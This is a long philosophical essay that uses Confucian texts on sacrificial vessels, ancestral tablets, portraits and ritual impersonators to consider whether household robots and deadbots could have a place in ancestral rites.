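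Even an object's significance, though, may depend on more than its place in a ceremony. *Carrying the Jade Tablet* (Mullis, 2005) discusses a token that Confucius carried as his lord's envoy, which is unrelated to the wooden tablets for ancestors. The *Analects* describes him bending forward as if the tablet were too heavy to lift, with the face of a man going into battle, and taking short steps as if following a line. Mullis argues that the tablet was already significant because people had used jade in rituals since the Neolithic. Confucius added to that significance by carrying it mindfully, whereas a careless envoy could have made it look ordinary in the same ceremony.

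The step from the dish to Zigong is harder to justify. If people had dignity only through a ceremonial role, anyone without a role at the moment would have no more dignity than the expensive pot. Confucius doesn't treat people that way. When the stables burned down while he was at court, he came back and asked whether anyone was hurt, without asking about the horses or first finding out what part the stable hands had in any rite.

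Fingarette could reply that stable hands also exchange greetings and owe one another courtesies, so they are never really outside ceremony. This is a fair reply, and it explains why a person doesn't lose dignity when a sacrifice ends, as a pot might. But it extends ceremony to nearly all of human life, and it doesn't explain why Confucius would worry more about a groom than about a dish, since both now have a place in ceremony. Fingarette says that everything in a ceremony is sacred and that each element has its own special characteristics, but this leaves open what the special characteristics of people are.

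### Whether a rite needs an inner life

Many of Fingarette's critics think the missing characteristic is a mind. Fingarette doesn't dispute that people have thoughts and feelings, but he denies that Confucius located virtue in a private inner realm. He also argues that the *Analects* lacks the picture, familiar in Western ethics, of an individual choosing at a crossroads. The historian Benjamin Schwartz answered in *The World of Thought in Ancient China* (1985) that Confucius cared a great deal about people's inner attitudes.

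The chapter that contains the vessel passage supports Schwartz, because in it Confucius approves of examining oneself and of declining a role, neither of which a vessel can do. Two passages after the talk with Zigong, he permits the disciple Qidiao Kai to take up a post, and is pleased when Qidiao Kai says he is not yet ready to do it faithfully (5.6). At the end of the chapter, Confucius complains that he has yet to meet anyone who can see his own errors and, in Eno's translation, "bring charges against himself within" (5.27).

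In *Analects* 3.10, Confucius says that at one great ancestral sacrifice he does not want to watch anything after the opening libation. Qin Jie (2024), in *《周易》“观盥而不荐”与《论语》“禘自既灌而往”通释*, connects this with a line in the *Book of Changes* about watching the purification at the start of a sacrifice but not the offerings. On Qin's interpretation, people judged Zhou rites by the virtue they could observe in the participants. Virtue shows most clearly in the opening acts, while the later offerings mainly show how lavish the goods are. If Confucius saw no virtue at the libation, he would have had no reason to watch the rest.

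The *hulian* is a millet dish, so it belongs with the food. If Qin is right, that part of the sacrifice reveals less about the participants, and the dish can serve its purpose perfectly in a ceremony that Confucius would have walked out of. This doesn't refute Fingarette, whose handshake example already required respect and trust. But it makes the dish a poor guide to what he requires of people, because a dish can't respect or trust anyone.

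Critics also complain that Fingarette loses sight of the individual. Slingerland (2001), in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, supports Steven Wilson's earlier argument that Fingarette made self-cultivation too communal and that the philosophers David Hall and Roger Ames made it too individual. Wilson proposed virtue ethics, the family of theories that centre on character, as a middle way. Mullis, who follows Hall and Ames, gives the example of two fathers who perform the same rites but raise their children differently, each according to his temperament and skills. The fathers are not interchangeable in the way that two altar dishes from the same mould are.

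In *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency*, Chan (2026) reassesses this dispute and defends what he takes to be Fingarette's central insight. He asks how ethical agency, the capacity to act well or badly, is possible without first assuming an inner, autonomous mind. He argues that agency is shared and grows out of bodily practice and relationships. He keeps what critics accused Fingarette of neglecting, including reflection, intention, choice and individuality, but treats these as part of shared ritual life rather than as belonging to an isolated self.

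Qidiao Kai's refusal shows how this might work, although applying the idea to him is an inference. He reflects and chooses, so his refusal would be hard to explain with a theory that left out reflection and choice. But he is reflecting on a particular post, and he gives his answer to the teacher who has approved his taking it. His decision would be hard to describe without mentioning both the post and the teacher. Chan's version can account for both the inner judgement and its setting, which makes it more persuasive than Fingarette's.

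Chan's account also makes a ritual participant less like a *hulian*. On his account, a person's part in a rite includes reflecting and intending, and the vessel does neither, whether alone or with others. Chan removes the requirement that an agent have a mind separate from all practice, but he does not show that something with no mind can be an agent.

In an earlier article, *Enactive Moral Agency in Wang Yangming*, Chan (2025) discusses a Ming dynasty philosopher who held that moral knowledge and action are inseparable. Chan argues that any moral mind must show itself through embodied interaction. If this is true, a robot that never engaged with anybody would lack a moral mind, but good behaviour, such as bowing at the right moment, would not prove that a robot had one.

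### From the dish to the robot

The aunt's conclusion is modest, and the comparison with the *hulian* supports most of it. If worth comes from having a place in the sacrifice, a mindless dish can have worth, and the family needn't find out whether the robot feels anything before they tell the children not to lean on it. Confucius was not talking about machines, so this argument extends what he said to Zigong.

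She still has to show that the robot has a place in the rite. Standing by the altar is not enough, since an electric fan might stand there too. Fingarette's dish is part of the ceremony itself. If the robot holds out the wine this year and a cousin does it next year, the family will probably say they held the same sacrifice both times. If so, there is more reason to revere the wine cup than the robot that holds it.

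It is also unclear who can give a robot such a place. Fingarette thinks human relationships have no proper shape until the rites give them one, so everything seems to depend on the particular rites people inherit. Confucius inherited those of the Zhou, which have no part for a robot. If families may add parts, they need a standard for doing so, because otherwise they could make anything sacred by bringing it into the hall.

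*Analects* 9.3 hints at a standard for changing ritual. Ritual prescribed a linen cap, but people had begun to wear silk because it was thriftier, and Confucius did the same. They had also begun to bow at the top of the steps, which he thought arrogant, so he kept bowing at the bottom. By that measure, a family that brings in the robot because the grandmother can no longer lift the wine jar has a better case than one that does so to impress the neighbours.

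If the robot does have a place in the ceremony, its worth would be like that of a ritual dish, which other people have a duty to care for (the *Book of Rites* has rules for implements). A nephew who dents a *hulian* wrongs his ancestors and perhaps his aunt, but not the dish. Having a place in the ceremony would not by itself make it possible to wrong the robot either.

Philosophers who propose to count robots as participants in rites have drawn on Fingarette's reading of this passage, and they want a stronger conclusion than the aunt does. Their difficulty is that Confucius compares a man to a vessel, and it doesn't follow that a vessel can come to resemble a man in the ways that matter for taking part in a rite. People call a good minister a pillar of the state, and no one concludes that a pillar could hold office. Zigong was already a person with a teacher to please and a career to manage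 before Confucius compared him to a *hulian*, and the comparison told him something about his value.

Something can have worth in a rite without taking part in it as people do. The sacrificial dish has that worth, but if the millet spills, the family will blame whoever was carrying the dish.

Fingarette's handshake example suggests a better premise, that a participant must have respect and trust without thinking about them. A robot easily meets the "without thinking" condition, as any inanimate object does, but having respect is harder. If respect is a settled readiness to treat others as their position in the rite requires, a well-made robot might have it, and relatives could gather evidence by watching what it does when something goes wrong. If respect must also be felt, watching will not be enough. Chan's emphasis on practice makes the behavioural evidence more relevant, but a robot would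 still need something that could properly be called intention.

A robot compared to a *hulian* might still be more than a dish. Zigong resembled the vessel in one respect and was much more than a vessel, and the same could be true of a robot that resembles it in another respect, such as having been manufactured. A robot running on a language model could even ask Zigong's question and, on being told it was a vessel, ask what kind. Zigong asked because he cared what his teacher thought of him, but a family could not tell whether the robot cared about the answer just from hearing it ask.

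## How sacrificial implements are made, used and disposed of

The *Book of Rites* could help the aunt make her case. It gives fairly practical signs that a dish has a place in the rite, most of which concern what a household does with the dish between sacrifices. The rules come from several chapters of different origin, and they disagree on one point.

### From the workshop to the ground

A household made its sacrificial implements before those for its own use. According to Chinese Text Project's *Qu Li II*, a chapter on correct conduct, the head of a clan prepares the vessels for sacrifice first, then the animals for the offering, and last the dishes for his own meals. Buildings follow the same order, with the ancestral temple first, then the stables, then the house. According to Chinese Text Project's *Wang Zhi*, a chapter of royal regulations, a Great officer, who ranks between the feudal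 lords and the ordinary officers, may not make vessels for private use until he has finished those for sacrifice.

Under the rules in *Qu Li II*, only people with income from land provide sacrificial vessels, and they provide the robes before the vessels.

People also took care in producing the grain for the vessels and the robes for the sacrifice. In the *Ji Tong*, a chapter on the meaning of sacrifice (Chinese Text Project), the king ploughs in the southern suburb to supply the grain, and the queen tends silkworms for the robes. They have plenty of others who could do this work, but they do it themselves to give their full sincerity, which the chapter equates with reverence.

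Some vessels then received blood. Chinese Text Project's *Za Ji II* describes how officials consecrated a new temple. A butcher carried a sheep up to the middle of the roof and stabbed it so that the blood ran down the front, and others killed fowls at the gate and the side rooms. The "more distinguished" vessels of the temple received the blood of a young boar. When the main hall of a palace was ready, its owner gave a feast but shed no blood, because the blood was a way of dealing with spirits. Plainer temple dishes presumably went into service without blood, so a vessel can't have needed consecration to be a sacrificial implement, although consecration is good evidence that it was one.

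The number of vessels depended on rank, so a guest could tell his host's rank by counting them. Chinese Text Project's *Li Qi*, a chapter whose title means "ritual vessels", allows the king 26 stemmed dishes, dukes 16, other feudal lords 12, and the two grades of Great officer 8 and 6. In *Za Ji II* Confucius complains that Guan Zhong, the minister with the small *qi*, had carvings on his grain vessels, which made it hard for his superiors to distinguish themselves from him. He is just as critical of another minister, Yan Pingzhong, for offering his ancestors pork shoulders too small to cover the dish, which made things hard for his inferiors because they would have had to offer even less.

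The texts disagree about whether a Great officer may borrow sacrificial vessels. According to *Wang Zhi*, he may not. But in the Chinese Text Project's text of *Li Yun*, a chapter on the origins of ritual, a Great officer who owns enough vessels never to need to borrow is violating ritual, and his conduct leads to disorder in the state. Kong Yingda (574–648), who wrote the standard subcommentary, reconciled the two rules by supposing that a landed officer made some vessels of his own but not a complete set. This works, but a simpler explanation may be that the first writer was worried about ministers who neglected their ancestors and the second about ministers who lived like lords.

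In *Qu Li II*, the exemplary person does not sell his family's sacrificial vessels even when he is poor, wear his sacrificial robes to keep warm, or cut down the trees on the family graves to build a house. An officer who left his state, whatever his reason, did not take the vessels across the border. He left them with someone of his own rank, and after crossing he set up a place for an altar and wailed facing home. Zheng Xuan (127–200 CE), the leading early commentator on the *Book of Rites*, explained that the officer chose someone entitled to use the vessels and hoped to come back for them.

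Under a rule in the *Qu Li I* (Chinese Text Project), the household burns worn-out robes and buries worn-out vessels, along with the tortoiseshell and stalks it used for divination and any sacrificial animal that has died. Zheng Xuan thought this was meant to stop people from treating these things disrespectfully. He added that burning the robes ensures nobody wears them again, and that people bury the rest because they don't know what the spirits do with it.

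### Why a ruler should give away a town instead

The best-known explanation of why vessels need guarding comes from the *Zuo Commentary*, in its entry for the second year of Duke Cheng of Lu (589 BCE). The army of Wei, a small state, was losing to Qi when Zhongshu Yuxi rescued the Wei commander. Wei offered him a town. He declined it and asked instead to hang his musical instruments in the arrangement proper to a feudal lord and to come to court with a lord's ornaments on his horses. Wei granted both requests.

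Confucius thought this a pity and said that it would have been better to give the man more towns. He said that vessels and titles are the only things a ruler must not lend, because they are what the ruler has charge of. Titles, he reasoned, produce trust, trust preserves the vessels, the vessels hold the rites (*qi yi cang li* 器以藏禮), the rites put into practice what is right, what is right produces benefit, and benefit keeps the people settled. A ruler who lends them has therefore handed over the government, and will lose the state as well. By the traditional dates, Confucius was born thirty-eight years after the battle, so if the remark is his, he was commenting on a past event.

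The vessels in this story are bells and harness, which don't hold food or offerings, so "vessel" in the famous phrase covers any object that marks a position in the ritual order. The town was surely worth more in taxes than the horse ornaments. But people on the road could recognize a lord by the ornaments, and they can no longer rely on that sign once a ruler hands the ornaments out as rewards.

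The rules on implements protected both rank and the ancestors. In *Li Yun*, Confucius says that people set out the liquor, tripods and instruments to bring down the spirits from above, including the ancestors. These arrangements are also supposed to order relations between ruler and minister, father and son, elder and younger brother, and husband and wife. A family that pawned its grain dish would have no proper vessel for offerings to its ancestors, and its neighbours could no longer tell its rank.

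Bronze implements weren't strictly necessary for showing reverence. Confucius also says in *Li Yun* that in the earliest rites people roasted millet, dug a hole in the ground to serve as a jar, scooped up the water with their hands and beat an earthen drum, and that even this seemed enough to express their reverence for the spirits.

None of these rules depends on the dish having interests. The list in *Wang Zhi* that bans the sale of temple vessels also bans the sale of weapons, unripe fruit and cloth of the wrong width. The reasons vary from item to item, so being on the list does not give a vessel the kind of dignity that laws against selling people confer.

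Blood consecration is a better test because it involves both an object and an animal. In *Mencius* 1A7, King Xuan of Qi sees a man leading an ox past the hall and learns that its blood will be used to consecrate a new bell. The king cannot bear the animal's frightened look and orders its release. When the man asks whether to give up the consecration, the king says no and tells him to use a sheep instead. Mencius sees the beginnings of a true king's humaneness in this pity for the ox, but he doesn't suggest that anyone should pity the bell.

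Zheng Xuan's explanation of burial suggests that the rule is mostly meant to prevent an insult to the spirits. If somebody dug out the old grain dish and fed pigs from it, the insult would be to the spirits who had eaten from it. Without his explanation, burial would look more like a kindness to the object itself than any of the other rules do, since a cracked dish is of no further use in the rite.

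### A *gu* that is no longer a *gu*

A household could follow all these rules and still end up with the wrong object. In *Analects* 6.25 (6.23 in some editions), Confucius exclaims of a *gu* 觚, a ritual drinking vessel, roughly, "A *gu* that isn't a *gu*! What a *gu*! What a *gu*!" He gives no context, so the commentators had to work out what was wrong with it.

Zhu Xi took the word *gu* to mean something with edges or corners. He thought the makers of Confucius's time had stopped putting edges on the vessel, but people still used the name. An older explanation, which goes back to the third-century scholar Wang Su, is that a *gu* was supposed to hold a modest measure and people had started drinking from it without restraint. Cheng Yi (1033–1107), whom Zhu Xi quotes, thought Confucius's complaint applied to everything that has a name and a standard, so that a ruler who has lost the way of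 a ruler is not a ruler.

It is hard to choose between Zhu Xi and Wang Su by looking at cups, because the names and shapes of ancient drinking vessels are so uncertain. Yan Buke's *《儀禮·士虞禮》所見廢爵、足爵、繶爵辨* (2020) shows this with three cups that mourners used for successive offerings after a burial. Scholars of the Song dynasty identified two of them as three-legged cups, and some modern scholars have taken all three for cups with a pair of ears. Yan argues that all three were ladle-shaped. The main evidence is a line in which the impersonator of the dead holds such a cup by the handle and the lady who takes it from him holds the foot. Yan places the *gu* in a group of five cups that ranks above all three, so even a cup chosen by mistake would have conveyed something about the occasion.

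The two explanations of 6.25 have different consequences for a machine, although neither commentator had machines in mind. For Zhu Xi, an implement stops being what it was when its maker changes its form. For Wang Su, misuse can have the same effect even if the form stays the same. Both can happen to a robot, since its owners can misuse it and its manufacturer can change its behavior overnight with a software update, leaving its appearance the same.

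### Rites built into objects

Recent philosophers have turned the phrase about vessels holding the rites into a general account of technology. *Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Dao*, criticises earlier work for only applying Confucian values to new devices. It revives three old ideas to explain how early Confucians thought people and technology were related.

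The first idea is that people create implements from images. In the *Book of Changes*, sages devise nets, ploughs and boats modelled on the book's six-line figures. The second is that things can evoke moral feelings. The phrase behind this idea comes from a conversation about mourning in the *Book of Rites*, where the disciple Ziyou explains that some rites restrain feeling while others deliberately use objects to arouse it. A mourner's rough hemp clothing is one example. The third is that makers embed the rites in *qi*. Together, these ideas are meant to explain how technology helps shape what people perceive and do, a broader question than whether a given device is good or bad.

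*An Ethical Investigation of “Hiding Rites in Artifacts” in Confucianism* (Zhang, 2024) focuses on the embedding of rites in artifacts and describes how each shapes the other. The rites govern how people design and use an artifact, so the artifact is a rite in material form. The artifact in turn strengthens the rites, and so gives people a moral education without words.

The carrying rules in *Qu Li II* show what such an education might involve, although connecting them with Zhang's account is an inference. An officer carries the king's objects above the level of his heart, the ruler of a state's level with it, and a Great officer's below it. If the object is his own lord's, he acts as if he could hardly lift it, however light it is. After some years of this, he would know the order of ranks through physical habit, without needing lectures, and might find it hard to forget.

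Zhang calls the embedding of rites the basic principle on which people in ancient China made things. This goes further than the passage in the *Zuo Commentary*, where Confucius discusses what a ruler should refuse to give away but not how to make things. Most ancient pots probably had no ritual meaning. But the observation that influence runs both ways doesn't depend on the historical claim, and it is easy to confirm with modern products.

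*Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life* (Sta. Maria 2025) includes a chapter, written with Elena Ziliotti, on abusive behaviour in the online game *League of Legends*. The game puts players into teams but ranks them individually, and the teams change from match to match. This design leads players to see teammates as temporary means to a higher rank and disposes them to insult each other or worse, even if nobody at the company favoured rudeness. The chapter recommends features that would encourage sympathetic understanding, respect and harmony between players.

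A product trains its users in some form of conduct, whether or not anyone has thought about which. Knowing this is useful to designers, but they still have to decide which forms deserve to be built in. The dishes in *Li Qi* taught people their place in a hierarchy that few would now want to restore. Zhang accepts that the old idea needs "creative transformation" before it can help govern technology today. The transformation would have to include a way of choosing among the rites.

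The account also cannot settle the argument about the family's robot. If every artifact trains its users, so does a supermarket trolley. A robot that sets the pace in a warehouse surely shapes how the people beside it move and when they rest. Only the more ordinary rules about making, lending and burying distinguish sacrificial implements from other objects.

### Two robots

Suppose a company buys a humanoid robot to move boxes in a warehouse, and a family buys the same model for its ancestral hall, where it hands over the wine at sacrifices and stands under a cloth the rest of the time. The discussion below applies the rules for vessels to both robots by inference.

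| Check | Robot in the warehouse | Robot in the ancestral hall |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It moves goods for paying customers | It helps the family present offerings to its ancestors |
| Consecration | Engineers test it and switch it on | The family dedicates it in a ceremony before its first sacrifice |
| Restricted use | It works any shift, in any building | It serves at sacrifices, and nobody may borrow it for a party |
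| Sale | The company resells it when a better model comes out | The family keeps it even when money is short |
| Disposal | Dealers take it for parts or scrap | The family retires it in a way that prevents any other use |

The warehouse robot, like a soup bowl, meets none of the criteria for a sacrificial implement, and a ceremony wouldn't change that. Film crews in China often burn incense on the first day of shooting, with the camera under a red cloth, but the camera is still ordinary equipment because the crew spends the following weeks filming with it.

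The hall robot could qualify, but the right-hand column describes what the family has to do year after year, and some of it would be awkward with a robot. Buying the robot to cook breakfast and passing it on to the ancestors when a newer one arrived would reverse the order in *Qu Li II*, where the household's own dishes come last. If the robot stops working when a subscription lapses, the family is in effect borrowing it, which might be tolerable, since borrowed vessels were normal for some officers. It would be worse if the robot sent video of the sacrifice to its manufacturer to train other robots, because the family would then be using the rite to supply a business.

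The same language model could run the robot in the hall and another in a warehouse at once, so it is unclear in what sense the family has reserved anything. Reserving the body is probably enough, because a foundry could pour cooking pots and altar dishes from one batch of bronze, and the rules applied to the altar dishes rather than to the metal.

Burying a worn-out robot with its lithium battery inside is a bad idea, but recycling the metal is hard to reconcile with *Qu Li I*, which required ancient households to bury worn-out bronzes even though they could have melted them down. A family could perhaps have the battery removed safely, erase the memory and bury the shell.

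The king's ploughing raises a more serious difficulty. He had labourers but did the work himself because the effort was part of the offering. A robot that lifts the wine jar because the grandmother can't is serving as her implement. But if the robot presents the wine because nobody wanted to get up early, the family has delegated the effort that *Ji Tong* requires of it. A dish can't create this problem because it can't do anyone's part for them, so the more the robot does alone, the less it resembles a vessel.

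The *Book of Rites* also expresses suspicion of ingenious machines. *Wang Zhi*, the chapter with the market rules, prescribes death for people who unsettle the public with "wonderful contrivances and extraordinary implements". Zheng Xuan illustrated this with a story from another chapter. When the mother of Ji Kangzi, the most powerful minister in Lu, died, the famous craftsman Gongshu Ban offered to lower her coffin with a machine. The family was about to accept when Gongjian Jia objected that Lu had its own precedents for these things, and asked Ban why he was trying out his cleverness on somebody else's mother. The family buried her without the machine.

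This is probably the closest the early ritual books come to a ruling on automation, and the ruling was against the machine. But Gongjian objected partly to Ban's motive, which was to use the funeral to show what he could do. A family that shows off its robot is open to the same objection, and even one that brought it in for the grandmother's sake would have to answer his point about precedent.

If the robot that the aunt defends goes back to the kitchen after the sacrifice and heats chicken for the rest of the year, it is a household utensil with an occasional ritual use. Her case would be much stronger if the robot had never left the hall.

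### Funerals for robot dogs

People in Japan have already held ceremonies to mark the end of robots' use. Sony began selling Aibo, a robot dog, in 1999, stopped production in 2006 and closed its repair service in 2014. Owners whose dogs broke down turned to A-Fun, a repair company that former Sony engineers had joined. Because no one made the parts any more, A-Fun could get them only from other Aibos.

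In January 2015 it arranged a funeral for a group of them at Kōfuku-ji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. At a later ceremony, in April 2018, 114 dogs lay in rows before the altar, with tags identifying the families they had belonged to, while priests chanted sutras and burned incense. That brought the number of dogs given funerals to about 800. Afterwards the technicians took the dogs apart to repair others. The humanoid that took vows in Seoul in May 2026 also did so in a Buddhist ceremony.

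We can learn little about Confucian categories from the Aibo funerals. Japanese temples also hold memorials for dolls and broken sewing needles, so such a service does not imply that its object was a person or even resembled one. The Aibos also had no part in any rite until they stopped working. Their owners had kept them as companions and were grateful to them or missed them. By contrast, the household in *Qu Li I* buried a dish because its ancestors had eaten from it, and would have had to do so even if everyone had found the dish ugly.

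The two practices also differ in whether they allow parts to be reused. The temple service made it acceptable to open up the dogs and take their parts, and some owners took comfort in the thought that their dog would keep another one working. Burial was meant to prevent any further use. A family that followed the old rule could not have given a neighbour the handle of its worn-out grain dish to mend a soup pot.

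## Ancestral tablets, portraits and impersonators

Confucian families have used several kinds of stand-in for the dead ancestors who receive offerings in an ancestral hall. In early China, a living relative sat in the ancestor's place and ate the food. A wooden tablet gave the spirit somewhere to rest, and later a painting showed the family what the ancestor had looked like.

Suppose the aunt collects her late father's letters and voice messages and pays an engineer to load them into the family's robot. At the next sacrifice, the robot sits in her father's chair, thanks everyone for coming and asks the youngest child about her swimming, all in his voice. It is now a deadbot, an AI system that imitates a particular dead person. It behaves rather like the relative who ate the food, but the family paid for it, as people pay for a painting.

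### The grandson in the grandfather's chair

Xunzi ended his essay on ritual by describing a sacrifice to a dead person. *Conversation from Beyond the Grave?* (Elder, 2019) quotes the passage at length. The host fasts, sweeps the site and sets out food. An impersonator (*shi* 尸, which also means "corpse") takes something from each dish and offers it, as if the dead person were tasting it. The host raises the toast himself instead of leaving it to a helper. Once the guests have gone, he changes out of his sacrificial robes into mourning clothes, returns to his place and weeps, as if the dead person had just left. Citing a note by Xunzi's translator Eric Hutton, Elder adds that the impersonator also gave the host a blessing.

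The impersonator was chosen for his kinship with the dead person rather than for skill at imitation. In the *Book of Rites*, Confucius tells a disciple that the impersonator must be a grandson of the dead person. If the grandson is too small, someone holds him, and if there is no grandson, the family chooses someone with the same surname. A grandson could therefore serve even as a baby, when he was too young to imitate his grandfather's way of talking. Appearance also mattered somewhat, since in the *Rites of Zhou*, an idealised account of the royal government, an official hands the impersonator the dead ruler's own clothes.

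An older impersonator had to sit very still, and *Qu Li I* uses "sit like an impersonator" as general advice on posture. When officers met a ruler's impersonator on the road, they got down from their carriages, and he had to bow in return. He held his full ritual rank only inside the temple. According to *Ji Tong*, the ruler goes out to meet the sacrificial animal but not the impersonator, because outside the gate people might still see the impersonator as the ruler's subject. Inside, a father faces north and serves his own son, the impersonator, which shows everyone how a son ought to serve a father.

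By these rules, the chair in the family's hall belongs to the grandson, whatever he thinks of robots.

### A piece of wood with a name on it

Commentators of the Han and Jin dynasties described the early tablet (*zhu* 主) as a square block with a hole through the middle that opened on all four sides, so it looked nothing like a person. In *'Seat of Soul' in Ancient Rites*, 彭 suggests that the tablet copied the cross-shaped plan of royal tombs from the late Shang dynasty, and that the hole marked a sacred centre where the soul lived. According to two early commentaries on the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, only the king and the feudal lords could have tablets.

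Cheng Yi, the philosopher who took Confucius's complaint about the *gu* to cover everything with a name and a standard, designed an ancestral tablet for later families. He specified chestnut wood, twelve Chinese inches high for the months of the year and thirty tenths of an inch wide for the days of the month, on a base four inches square for the seasons. Because these measurements came from the calendar, the tablet would have been the same size whatever the ancestor's height.

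The writing on such a tablet and the family's treatment of it tie it to one person. In Zhu Xi's *Family Rituals*, somebody with good handwriting inscribes the tablet at the graveside and the family takes it home. When the next generation takes over the sacrifices, they rewrite the inscription to call the dead man grandfather instead of father. After several generations, the family stops sacrificing to him individually and buries the tablet by his grave.

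A portrait, by contrast, is meant to look like the ancestor. Sparrow and Zhang explain that families wanted the "true likeness" of someone who had recently died, or a reconstruction of someone who had died long ago. Worshippers could then picture the ancestor as physically present. Families now also use photographs, and some shrines have digital frames that show several pictures in turn.

### From impersonators to portraits

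In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, Wang (2026) describes two major changes in these rites, the tablet replacing the impersonator and the portrait replacing the tablet. Wang, a doctoral student in philosophy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates the decline of the impersonator and the spread of the tablet to the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BCE. From the Tang dynasty (618–907) onward, portraits became popular too.

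This is too simple, as parts of Wang's own account show. 彭 (2015), in *"Ancestral Tablets" and "Ancestor Images"*, places both tablets and impersonators in the rites before 221 BCE, so the tablet already existed when the impersonator disappeared. Images came into use around the beginning of the Han dynasty, and Buddhism, which brought its own sacred images, made them more popular. Tablets and portraits then coexisted for centuries. Photography ended the painting of ancestor portraits, but 彭 notes that the tablet has kept some of its influence.

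Officials preferred tablets to portraits. According to Wanli Cheng (2023), in *Examining Tang and Song Yingtang Image Halls from a Clan Sacrificial Perspective*, the Han regulations and the Tang code both called for wooden tablets rather than portraits, and the Tang code no longer included the impersonator rites. People used portraits anyway. In 745, Yang Songgui set up a table with portraits of his parents and made offerings there for more than ten years. Image halls, which held portraits, began as memorials to eminent Buddhist monks and suited families whose rank didn't entitle them to a temple. The eleventh-century historian Sima Guang made image halls an accepted place for family sacrifice, and Zhu Xi later made the shrine the centre of ancestor worship.

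The reason people gave up impersonators is less clear. In a saying their students recorded, Cheng Yi and his brother Cheng Hao said that later generations were no longer willing to perform the rite because they thought only about who outranked whom. This is plausible, since a father had to serve his own son when the son acted as the impersonator.

### One whisker too many

Cheng Yi thought that families should not sacrifice to portraits. Wang quotes him as saying that a portrait would have to be accurate in every detail, because with one whisker too many it is someone else.

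If a portrait represents a grandfather only by resembling him, a poor likeness represents him poorly, and it may look more like his cousin. A tablet avoids this problem because it has his name on it. The family could also write his name under the portrait, but then the name would identify him and the painting would only be decoration.

Wang thinks Cheng Yi was worried that worshippers would take the picture for the real recipient of the sacrifice, not that it would be inaccurate. This is a generous reading, since Cheng Yi's remarks are about whiskers. Still, a deadbot carries both risks, and better engineering makes the family less likely to honour a stranger but more likely to mistake the machine for the dead man.

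A deadbot can also go wrong in far more ways than a painted portrait, which is finished once. It produces new sentences at every visit, and the dead relative might never have said any of them. Yang (2024), a philosopher at Fudan University, argues that digital resurrection can imitate the voice and speech of the dead but cannot present their lived experience.

Two participants in the interview study *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* raised objections similar to Cheng Yi's. One said that an AI very different from the person they remembered would make them realise that it was "not truly them". The other called such a system a collection of data.

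Some services don't invent anything. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, which retrieves stories that customers recorded while they were alive, and StoryFile, which selects a recorded video answer. Cheng Yi's complaint about inaccurate whiskers in portraits would apply less to these recordings. But such a system can't discuss the youngest child's swimming unless the grandfather mentioned it in a recording, so it is more like a photograph album than an impersonator.

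Scholars of the Ming and Qing dynasties defended ancestral portraits. They argued that a portrait, like the impersonator before it, shows the family a figure of the dead, and that even a sage would not forbid a practice people feel so strongly about. They also held that spirits have no single support (*shen wu zhuan yi* 神無專依), so a spirit that can settle on a wooden tablet can also settle on a painting. The Qing scholar Fang Junshi thought portraits were better than tablets or impersonators. He said that a slightly inaccurate portrait would do, because a sincere descendant is already connected with his ancestors.

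Anyone who believes in the spirits can accept this reply to Cheng Yi, but taken alone it would allow almost any object to qualify, even an umbrella stand. An umbrella stand is ruled out because nobody makes offerings to a grandfather before it, so the family's practice must partly determine which objects qualify.

The reply is also a weaker defense of deadbots than it seems. If sincerity makes up for a wrong whisker in a portrait, it also makes up for the lack of any likeness in a plain chestnut tablet, so the family doesn't need a machine that talks.

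### Longing or contact

Xunzi and Zhu Xi give very different answers about whether anyone comes to the sacrifice. For Xunzi, sacrifice expresses the longing and remembrance of the living. He says that exemplary people regard it as part of the human way, while the common people regard it as serving ghosts. In his account, the impersonator gives the host somebody to pour wine for but doesn't house a spirit. Xunzi repeats "as if" throughout the description.

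Scholars disagree about how many early Confucians thought like this. The twentieth-century philosopher Feng Youlan called Confucian sacrifice poetic rather than religious. *Why Sacrifice?* (2025) argues against this tradition of interpretation, claiming that early Confucians accepted that spirits exist but based sacrifice on human feelings, especially remembrance, gratitude and awe. It argues that they are unlikely to have built a moral order on something they thought imaginary. That may be true of most of them, but this view doesn't easily explain Xunzi's remark about the common people.

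Zhu Xi thought that sacrifice makes real contact with the dead. He believed that a person's vital breath (*qi* 氣) disperses after death, but that descendants are made of the same breath. In a passage that Wang quotes, he says that a slight connection therefore remains, and that descendants who sacrifice with complete sincerity and reverence can reach their ancestors. Descent can't have been the only link he recognised, because he also prayed to Confucius, who wasn't his ancestor. Tillman connects those prayers with Zhu Xi's claim to have inherited the Confucian Way in *Zhu Xi's Prayers to the Spirit of Confucius*.

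Neither Xunzi nor Zhu Xi discussed machines, but their views suggest different tests for a robot that stands in for a dead grandfather. Xunzi would ask whether it helps the family feel and express their grief properly, which they could find out by trying it. Zhu Xi would ask whether the family reaches the grandfather through it. A lifelike voice is not evidence of this, because the software would produce the same voice either way.

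### Elder's argument from the impersonator

In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from more than 8,000 lines of text messages written by her late friend Roman Mazurenko. When another friend asked it whom it loved most, it answered "Roman", which the friend found exactly like Mazurenko. His mother approved of the bot, but some of his friends were uneasy about it.

Elder uses the case to set out three worries about such chatbots. The chatbots might stop mourners from moving on, take the place of living company, or encourage people to value a friend for the conversation he provides rather than for himself.

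Elder answers with Xunzi's position in an ancient debate about mourning. The Mohists, a rival school that judged customs by their usefulness, wanted simple burials and a quick return to work. In the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, the philosopher Zhuangzi sings after his wife's death because he has come to see it as a natural change. Xunzi thought that grief was like a wound, and that a deep one takes a long time to heal. In his view, people had devised rituals to help by prolonging feelings that were too brief and limiting those that were excessive, and he did not object to rituals for being artificial.

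Elder concludes that if an impersonator could help people mourn, a program might too. It would let them thank the dead person and hear thanks in return. Elder adds that clinical psychologists have stopped treating a continuing bond with the dead as a failure to recover.

The defence has conditions. Mourners should use the bot with the support of other people, not as a private retreat. Their access to it might become shorter and rarer over time, as Xunzi's mourners moved the corpse away by stages. Or the family might keep it so that a grandchild could find out what talking to grandfather had been like. Builders shouldn't aim for photorealism or for a bot that passes the Turing test, which a machine does if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In 2019 builders could easily avoid passing that test, but language models now converse so well that a builder would have to limit one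 deliberately.

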